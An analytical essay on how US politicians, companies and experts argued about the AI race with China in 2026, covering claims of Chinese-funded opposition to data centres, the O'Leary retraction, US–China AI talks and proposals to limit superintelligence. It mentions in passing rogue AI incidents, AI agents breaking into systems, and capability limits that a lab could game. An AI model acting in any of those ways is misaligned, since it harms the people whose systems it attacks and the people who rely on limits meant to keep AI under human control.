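By then, fear of AI was an acceptable opinion in Washington. Steve Bannon, one of the fiercest China hawks of Trump's first term, had called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had introduced bills to restrict its use in fields such as medicine and banking. Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Sanders was unusual in wanting to work with China on the problem. According to Responsible Statecraft, he was the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on it. As a left-wing senator with two Chinese guests, he was also much easier than Bannon to accuse of softness towards Beijing.

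People who wanted talks with China could ask for them more safely if they also took a tough line on its government. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that tries to persuade conservatives to care about AI safety. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that, when asked about the coming summit between Trump and Xi, he said America must negotiate "from a position of strength" and that the Chinese Communist Party was obviously an adversary. This resembles the discourse mirroring that Cerny and Truex described, though Steinhauser may also simply believe what he said. Either way, he was supporting talks on AI between the two governments in terms that conservatives could use without sounding like Sanders.

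### Data centres and Chinese money

Most people who oppose a data centre near their home are worried about electricity bills, water or the landscape, and don't object to the idea of a race against China. In 2026 some prominent Americans still accused them of serving Beijing, reasoning that anything that slows data centre construction helps China win.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". On *All-In*, a podcast by wealthy technology investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to feel as though the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report, noted that many promoters of the foreign-funding theory had money in AI. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mostly lobbies for cryptocurrency,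 published a report that blamed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists. The institute's report had little direct evidence of a campaign, and several of the groups it named denied having any Chinese funding.

The theory soon reached Congress. In early June Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on it. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a "network of foreign actors" that he said the Chinese Communist Party led. Cotton was more careful than Burgum about ordinary opponents. He wrote that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy prices and natural resources, and wanted laws to protect their communities, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign* (2026).

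OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published the day Cotton wrote his letter, reported that the company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. The operators of one group had used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons against data centres, which they posted while posing as Americans. OpenAI thought a private Chinese firm was probably running the accounts for provincial government clients. In late August, Elon Musk's social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 had posted about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reported X's finding along with evidence that opposition to data centres was already widespread.

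Those 200 accounts were a tenth of one percent of the ones X found. OpenAI's evidence is more useful because the company also assessed whether the operation had an effect. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, said that the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign the Chinese operation had influenced it. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if Americans thought foreigners were behind the opposition, so its denial is more credible than one from an environmental group.

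Specialists without a stake in data centres were sceptical too. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that experts found the larger theory far-fetched. Samm Sacks, a scholar at New America, told Capelouto she thought Chinese state media were "riding that wave" of American anger rather than starting it. Darren Linvill, whose team at Clemson University tracks foreign influence online, told NPR, "We haven't found much". He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them when so many real people already held the view.

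Opinion changed so quickly that outside interference seems more plausible. American voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby in August 2025, but by May 2026, 71 percent were against it. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites both polls and agrees that people should consider foreign involvement. When he checked the claims, he found mostly ineffective bot farms, negative coverage in state media, and a billionaire aligned with the Communist Party who funds fringe left-wing groups. He wrote that such groups had helped to block data centres in one or two places. That deserves attention, but it can't explain why a national majority is opposed. In a YouGov survey that Walker cites, even a third of Republicans thought new data centres were bad for the country.

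Americans were also paying to shape the argument. Capelouto mentions a *WIRED* report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Such payments don't punish anyone for dissenting, but they can make a view look more popular than it is, and a doubter who sees many of these videos may conclude that hardly anyone shares the doubt.

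### Kevin O'Leary's retraction

Kevin O'Leary, an investor and star of the television show *Shark Tank*, planned a huge data centre complex called Stratos near the Great Salt Lake in Utah. Local opposition grew in May, and he told interviewers that his staff had traced it to two "cells" in the state that were working for the Chinese Communist Party. "There's no question about it," he said on one programme. He named the groups as Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democrats run for office.

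A spokeswoman for the Alliance said O'Leary spoke of millions of dollars from China. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found that its income was around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade. Gabrielle Finlayson of Elevate said nobody paid the firm to make its posts, "let alone any foreign government".

On 25 June O'Leary wrote that he had "no evidence" that either organization, or three people he had named, received money from China or its Communist Party. Fox News, which had broadcast many of his claims, said it knew of no such evidence either and apologized on air (quoted in Berger, *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers*). The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that a Utah state senator who had repeated the story also apologized. O'Leary issued his correction after receiving a legal demand letter, and he told FOX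 13, a Utah television station, that he still believed China was spreading misinformation about data centres.

The two organizations and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation on 15 July. They say the accusations lost them money, damaged their reputations and exposed them to continuing threats to their safety. According to the complaint, Finlayson had appeared in one video about the project, and Joshua Kanter, the Alliance's founder, had made no public statement about it. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab", and Fox said it had corrected the record on every programme involved (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money*).

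If a court accepts their account, this will be the best-documented penalty in any of these AI disputes. For now it is an allegation, and it concerns a local building project. Neither group set out to argue about AGI. Dominic Ng and Judy Chu faced the same kind of accusation in 2023, though neither had proposed a gentler China policy, and in both cases other people quickly pushed back.

In Utah, politicians risked more by supporting the project than by opposing it. Stuart Adams, the state senate president and one of the project's main advocates, lost his seat in June after 20 years in the legislature. Two county commissioners who had voted for it lost their primaries. O'Leary cut the building area to a quarter of the original site. The accusation of helping China evidently did little to sway voters who were worried about their water, though it may frighten people whose careers depend on Washington.

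### Nvidia and the chip controls

Nvidia openly opposed export controls on AI chips, one of the main hawkish policies, but it did not question the race itself. According to Transformer, the company argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade group for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other companies also resisted tighter controls.

Nvidia also had allies in power. Some of Trump's advisers measured success by how widely the world used American technology, which suited Nvidia because it wanted to sell more chips. Anthropic, which favoured tighter controls, had been closer to the Biden administration's view. Nvidia's dissent is weak evidence about the risk of rejecting the race altogether, because the company was arguing about how to win and the White House partly agreed with it.

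### Critics with good platforms

Several people kept respectable positions despite rejecting much more of the race claim than Nvidia did. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, has posts at the Asia Society and Stanford and teaches at the University of Washington. In a 2026 essay published with the Asia Society, he argued that AI has no finish line and that America and China are pursuing different goals.

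In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin compares the race to the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin thinks America is chasing superintelligence, the stag, by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI into factories and hospitals. He recommends that both countries concentrate on the hares for now and pursue the stag together once they know how to manage the risks.

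The stag hunt comparison has a weak point, because nobody can succeed alone in a stag hunt, but American companies believe they can build superintelligence without China. The argument for racing depends on their being right. Graylin would have to show that a lone winner gains nothing lasting. He tries to do this by pointing out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years and by arguing that software is almost impossible to keep secret.

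Near the start, he says he does not wish "to suggest naïveté about Chinese strategic ambitions", answering an accusation before anyone has made it. He grants that export controls serve "legitimate national security purposes" and that officials may have intelligence he hasn't seen. He presents his proposals, including narrower controls and talks with China on AI safety, as ways to improve America's strategic position, and adds that changing course "does not require abandoning competition".

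Graylin was much blunter as a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* than in his essay. He called the belief that China would win if America slowed down "complete BS". The host, James Lindsay, had made it easier for him to be blunt by remarking that nobody could really be said to have won the electricity race. The essay reads like discourse mirroring, and Graylin had good reason to expect questions about his long career in China. But people swear more in conversation than in print, and he could sincerely believe every concession in the essay. He made the same argument in both places, and the essay's careful phrasing didn't hide his opinion.

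Other writers accepted that there was an AI race but disagreed about its goal. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argued that using AI widely matters more than building the most powerful model, and that people won't accept it in their work unless they trust it. They recommended independent safety tests and protection for workers, under a heading about how the West can win "the AI Deployment Race". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published the essay in a series meant to challenge groupthink, so at least one institution was looking for dissent. But the essay would leave a reader more convinced that there was a race to win.

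Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar argument in testimony to Congress. He said China was "running several different AI races" at once and that the eventual winner would be whoever turned AI into broad economic and social gains. He also supported export controls and help for building data centres. Legislators had invited him to testify, and he corrected the idea of a sprint to AGI without arguing against competition.

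Three critics spoke more plainly. Sacks asked "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" and told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai at which a Chinese participant complained that Trump's AI Action Plan had made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warned that American policymakers were working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China. He and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote that officials in Washington often asked them who was winning the AI race, and that they answered, "Artificial intelligence is winning". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge in Britain and presumably has less need of Washington's approval. He had called the race a fiction, and he warned that believing in it could make it come true.

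Officials still ask Sheehan questions, whether or not they agree with his answers, so they have not shut him out. These examples are good evidence against the claim that disputing the AI race ends a career. They are much weaker evidence that doing so is safe, because the list would not include people who lost their platforms or never got one. Most of the people listed were also well established before the argument over AI became so heated.

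### Evidence of people keeping quiet

Everyone in these cases spoke up, so the cases can't show how many others wanted to but didn't. Krueger told Sanders that holding the panel showed "a lot of bravery", and Responsible Statecraft wrote that China had become "a dirty word" in Washington. Both remarks suggest that people saw something to fear, but they came from sympathizers describing the atmosphere. No other prominent politician joined Sanders in calling for cooperation in April. Some may have been afraid to, and others probably thought he was wrong.

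Testimony from people who work on AI policy would be more useful, especially if it were specific. A congressional aide might describe cutting a sentence that questioned the race, and still have the memo's earlier draft. A researcher might name a job that disappeared after an employer read an article. It would also help to hear from people who have left the field, since they have less to lose by being frank, and from anyone who felt pressure in the other direction. Cerny and Truex collected accounts like these about China policy in general. A similar study of AI policy would have to ask about the race directly, since someone can feel free to question tariffs and still avoid questioning the AI race.

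Anonymous interviews would show that some people keep quiet, but not how many. Social scientists can estimate the number with a list experiment. Researchers give half the respondents four unremarkable statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same question with a fifth statement added, for example "The United States does not need to reach AGI before China". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference suggests that 40 percent accept the fifth. If only 25 percent say so when asked openly, about 15 percent are hiding the view.

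Those figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. With 250 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the estimate could easily be off by 17 or 18 percentage points, more than the gap in the example. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 6,000 respondents. Cerny and Truex drew only 495 respondents from the whole foreign policy field, and far fewer people specialize in AI.

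An easier test is to watch what people say when the risk of dissent changes. If researchers and politicians who had never publicly questioned the race began to favour talks with Beijing once a Republican president did, some of them had probably held that view already and waited until it was safer to say so. Others would just be following their party, and we could only tell the two groups apart by knowing what they had said in private beforehand.

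## What happened when the White House softened towards Beijing

For most of the years after 2017, people in Washington who wanted a milder China policy disagreed with both the president and Congress. By late 2025, President Donald Trump wanted a deal. He courted Xi Jinping and said things about China that few doves would have dared to say. If fear of looking soft had kept doubters quiet, his example should have made it safer to speak up about China, and perhaps about the AI race too.

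The effect of the White House's softer stance is hard to isolate because other things changed in the same months. AI systems became more capable and caused some alarming incidents, Americans were already warming to China, and much of Congress faced an election in November 2026.

### The truce

In May 2025 the United States and China cut the tariffs they had imposed on each other that spring, and Star-Telegram's *The Subtle Show of Force Behind Trump's Softer China Tones* dates the softer American approach from then. China had also restricted its exports of rare earths, minerals that most modern technology needs, and American executives called Trump to warn that they would have to close factories. An analyst quoted in Truthdig's *Trump vs. His China Hawks* suspects that this made the president doubt advisers who had told him America held all the leverage.

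Trump and Xi agreed a broader truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Its main terms were lower tariffs, new Chinese purchases of American soybeans, and a pause in some of each side's harshest export controls (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *Surveying the Experts*). In January 2026 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better AI chip than the H20 he had permitted the year before. In May he made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017, and Xi came to Washington in September. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). By then they had extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

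Trump's language changed more than his government's policy did. Around the Beijing visit he welcomed Chinese students, defended purchases of American farmland by buyers linked to China, and dismissed espionage as something both countries did, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump’s China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* (2026). But the average American tariff on Chinese goods was 31.6 percent in February 2026, almost three times its level when he took office, according to an estimate cited by The Wire China. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote use of advanced chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users.

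A change of tone is still useful for this test because labels such as "soft on China" are mostly used to punish people for what they say, and the president was now saying the same kinds of things.

### Hawks under orders

Trump had appointed many China hawks, and they ended up defending a policy they had spent years opposing. A former Trump official told Politico in April 2026 that the bureaucracy was "under orders from the president not to disrupt this truce" and that "they're all walking on eggshells". Citing anonymous sources, Nerozzi and Messerly (2026) report in *'Walking on eggshells'* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller enforced the order. A White House spokesman said that every official "plays from one playbook, President Trump's playbook", but did not describe any such order.

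Reports that China hawks were keeping quiet had started before the Busan meeting. Bloomberg's *China Hawks Grow Queasy Over Trump's Push for Deals With Beijing* (2025) described hawks who feared that the administration was sidelining them as the technology industry gained influence. Three weeks later, *Trump is poised to end Washington's Decade of the China Hawks* (Smith, 2025), by the editor of Semafor, reported that many hawks were "holding their tongues in public" while complaining in private that Trump had wasted the last good chance to confront China. It added that everyone who wanted to do business in Trump's Washington seemed to be doing the same, so the caution wasn't limited to China.

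At a trade conference in April 2026, the political scientist Daniel Drezner asked a senior Trump official why the administration pressed its European allies harder than it pressed China. The official grew defensive and insisted that Trump had been very tough. His main evidence was that a Chinese negotiator had called the official himself tough. Afterwards, a former member of the administration told Drezner that its China hawks were suffering from "severe cognitive dissonance". Drezner, who recounts the exchange in *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks* (2026), is a scathing critic of Trump's foreign policy, and one bad-tempered answer doesn't show what the official believed.

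Some hawks probably accepted the truce on its merits. Alexander Gray, who worked on Trump's first National Security Council, told Politico that China remained a long-term threat and that a trade settlement would give America time to rebuild its military and industry. Bessent's allies call him a committed hawk who thinks it would be ruinous to undo decades of economic dependence quickly. An official could use these arguments to support the president without giving up a hard view of China. The arguments may be sincere, but a hawk who wanted to keep his job would also make them. It is just as hard to tell whether doves who echo the hard line believe it.

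The pressure on hawks in 2026 was different from the pressure on doves, though. A president can reasonably expect his staff to carry out his policy, and Barack Obama's White House used the same authority when it told the Pentagon to stop talking about great power competition. The doves who spoke to Cerny and Truex mostly described a looser pressure, a sense of what colleagues and future employers would think of them. A reputation for being naive stays with officials after they leave the government, when the president's orders no longer apply to them.

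Pressure over China depends on who holds power as well as on ideology, and a president can push for a harder or softer line. But he can't so easily lift the pressure that comes from everyone else. Truthdig counts Mike Waltz, who lost his post as national security adviser in 2025, among the hawks Trump sidelined. Waltz had also embarrassed the White House by letting a journalist into a private chat about air strikes. He went on to become ambassador to the United Nations, so his hawkish views evidently didn't bar him from another senior post.

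Oren Cass, whose economic ideas have influenced Vice President JD Vance, told Politico that the administration had many younger staff who were "far more hawkish than would have been imaginable in 2016", while Trump's own position hadn't changed. A junior researcher who wanted a career in government had reason to pay attention to this next generation. Experts also doubted that the thaw would last. When Lin and colleagues surveyed 79 former officials and China specialists in December 2025, 57 percent disagreed that relations were more stable than a year earlier. They split almost evenly over whether 2026 would bring more cooperation, more antagonism or neither. The sample wasn't random, and most respondents had more than 20 years' experience. But anyone who shared their doubts would have been unwise to publish a dovish article just because Trump had softened.

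### Congress and the voters

Congress largely kept to the hard line. After Trump allowed the H200 sales, members of both parties introduced more than 20 bills to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. Trump had also been saying that Chinese carmakers might be welcome, so a few days before he flew to Beijing, a bipartisan House group proposed banning cars that run on Chinese software or hardware. John Moolenaar, the Republican who now chairs the House Select Committee, publicly advised the president against selling China technology that its military could use. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, led a letter urging Trump not to let Beijing dictate policy on Taiwan.

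Lawmakers took the same line on AI. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, titled in part "American Dominance", the Republican Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more to the country's future than beating China in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) found support in both parties for keeping the US lead in AI.

On 20 November, the day after Trump's friendly meeting in Shenzhen, Moolenaar and the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee released a report called *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It followed an investigation, begun in April, of American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees also asked whether the United States offered companies a good alternative to cheap Chinese models. The question is sensible,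 but awkward for anyone who measures victory in the AI race by how much of the world uses American AI.

Both chairmen are Republicans, and they took a harder line than the president without any obvious penalty. Trump's truce silenced people who worked for him, but it gave members of Congress a new reason to sound tough, which was to stop him from conceding too much. It also let Democrats call a Republican president soft. A Democrat who might have welcomed the talks therefore had to consider whether the rest of the party was about to campaign against the talks.

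Some people took a milder view. Two bipartisan delegations from Congress visited China between September 2025 and June 2026. Adam Smith, a Democrat from Washington state who went on the first, said afterwards, "We have got to figure out how to coexist with them." Jessica Chen Weiss, a longtime critic of the China consensus, told the South China Morning Post that it had broken down. The 20 bills suggest that the consensus still held, at least on chips.

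Voters had softened towards China more than their representatives had. In April 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of Americans had a favourable view of China, up 6 points, though a large majority still had an unfavourable one. The Chicago Council asks about policy instead, and by September 2026 a majority of its respondents preferred cooperation. Its question makes people choose between two ways of dealing with China's rising power, to "undertake friendly cooperation and engagement" or to "actively work to limit the growth of China's power". Someone who wants to trade with China and also to restrict its chips has to pick one, which makes the public look more divided into camps than it probably is.

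The Chicago Council reported a turn towards cooperation in July 2025, three months before Busan, so Trump's diplomacy there can't have started it. The tariff fight and the tariff cuts that May might have. A member of Congress who sounds milder in 2026 than in 2023 may only be responding to the polls. Neither poll question mentions AI, so a voter who chose cooperation may still want America to win the race.

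### Talking to Beijing about AI

The two governments had first held official talks on AI on 14 May 2024, under Joe Biden, when Washington's consensus on competing with China was at its strongest. The meeting was unsuccessful. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they hadn't seemed particularly interested.

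"That's all changed in the past few weeks," Sullivan said in May 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the reversal to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic. Bessent led the preparations for the United States, and Liao Min, a vice finance minister, was involved for China. One worry was that criminals or other groups outside government would misuse powerful open-source tools, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*.

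A few days earlier Bessent had criticized Bernie Sanders for asking two Chinese academics how to regulate AI. A government negotiating in private is different from a senator giving foreign advisers a public platform. But the same activity also seems to have been considered respectable for a Treasury secretary with a reputation for toughness and suspect for a socialist.

The talks grew more formal through the year. Before Xi's visit in September, American officials wanted to discuss joint monitoring of cyberattacks by AI systems, and proposed asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, as The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported. The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House then announced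 a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

These were real steps, but people could support them without doubting the race. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Carnegie's researchers supported safety talks but rejected any deal that traded chips for Chinese safety promises, and they thought a broad truce over AI was neither realistic nor desirable. Former officials defended the talks in July on grounds that a hawk could accept without changing any beliefs about China, arguing that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

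James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Northern Virginia, made a similar case on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. He wanted "permanent, serious" dialogue with China, and argued that the Chinese Communist Party didn't want "rogue AI agents" breaking into its computers and water systems any more than Americans did. Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) call him a top technology lawmaker in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*. His argument depends on Beijing's self-interest, not on trust. He took a much smaller risk than Sanders had in April, because he holds a safe seat and was supporting something a Republican president had already begun. Unlike Sanders, he could ask for cooperation without inviting the charge that he was undermining the government.

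### Proposals to limit AI

Some proposals in late 2026 went much further than talks. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. The magazine Reason, which reported this in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), thought the bill far too broad.

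A bill to stop American companies from building superintelligence contradicts the claim that America must build it first, which makes it better evidence of open dissent than meetings with Chinese officials. But it hasn't become law, and its sponsors were already on the left of Congress, so they had less to lose than a moderate from a marginal seat.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI are more surprising critics, because Altman once warned of a Chinese AGI project and Brockman gave money to a fund that fought rules it thought would help China. On 30 November 2026 they proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI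 can get* (2026).

They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when a system had reached a limit. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A laboratory could stay under the limit while using other kinds of training to make its model more powerful. But Kaplan offered to work on the idea. Both companies were now treating a slower pace as a possibility, though supporters of an agreement among American laboratories would still have to answer the question David Krueger kept hearing, "What about China?"

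### Lower cost, greater alarm or self-interest

All this could have happened because the penalties for dissent fell, because fear of AI grew, or because politicians and companies were looking after themselves. More than one of these explanations can be true, and different people may have had different reasons, but each explanation leads to different expectations.

| What to look at | If dissent became less costly | If people became more alarmed about AI | If self-interest drove it |
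|---|---|---|---|
| When people spoke up | Soon after the truce of October 2025 | After Mythos and later AI incidents | When an election or a costly new rule was near |
| What they had thought before | They already had doubts in private | They had few doubts, or milder ones | It matters little |
| Their views on tariffs and Taiwan | Milder as well | Unchanged | Whatever voters or customers prefer |
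| If a hawkish president follows | They go quiet | They carry on | They follow the new incentives |

The timing suggests that alarm about AI, more than warmer relations with Beijing, led to the talks and the bill. Critics attacked Sanders for holding his panel even though Trump and Xi had been at peace for six months. The official talks revived after Mythos appeared. Sanders and Casar's bill followed a summer of what Curi called rogue AI incidents, including one in which independent researchers investigated a hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. An employee had also just left Anthropic and said publicly that neither it nor OpenAI was taking the dangers seriously. Biden's government had held talks on AI when the hard line was at its strongest, so the 2026 talks don't by themselves show that the line had weakened.

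Trump himself doesn't fit that explanation well. He had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, and at the September summit it was Xi who stressed human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Perhaps his advisers were alarmed and he was happy to have another agreement to announce. The truce probably made the agreement easier to reach, whatever first prompted it. It also gave Sanders a retort to his critics.

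The politicians may have been acting out of self-interest. Most voters disliked the idea of a data centre nearby, and criticising AI companies had become politically useful even in places where Sanders is not popular. The news site that published Robles and DiMolfetta noted that Senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech in Georgia, a closely divided state, to attack Silicon Valley "titans" who build themselves bunkers while warning of extinction. He may well mean it, but he didn't have to overcome a fear of speaking, because the audience was on his side.

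OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to want an agreed limit. It might head off a harsher law such as Casar's, and it would hold back rivals who were trying to catch up. Altman and Brockman also know more than almost anyone about what their unreleased models can do, which could give them grounds for alarm. If OpenAI reached an agreed threshold before its competitors, stopping there would suggest alarm rather than self-interest, while claiming that the measure needed revising would suggest the opposite.

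To find out whether dissent became safer, researchers would need to measure private and public views separately, and more than once. Suppose that in 2025, 30 percent of AI policy specialists doubted the AI race when asked anonymously, and 10 percent had said so in public. If the figures a year later were 30 and 25, hardly anyone would have changed their mind, but many would have found it safer to speak. If they were 50 and 30, more specialists would have doubts, but the same share as before would be hiding them. Nobody seems to have collected real figures in 2025.

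On China policy, Cerny and Truex's 2023 survey offers a partial substitute. Researchers could repeat it to see whether people who report pressure still give tougher answers under their own names than anonymously. If that difference had disappeared by 2027, the pressure to sound hawkish would probably have eased. If named respondents now gave milder answers than anonymous ones, particularly those who wanted jobs under Trump, that would suggest the pressure had reversed. Researchers would have to add a question about AI, since someone may now feel free to praise trade with China but still think it unwise to say that America needn't win the AI race.
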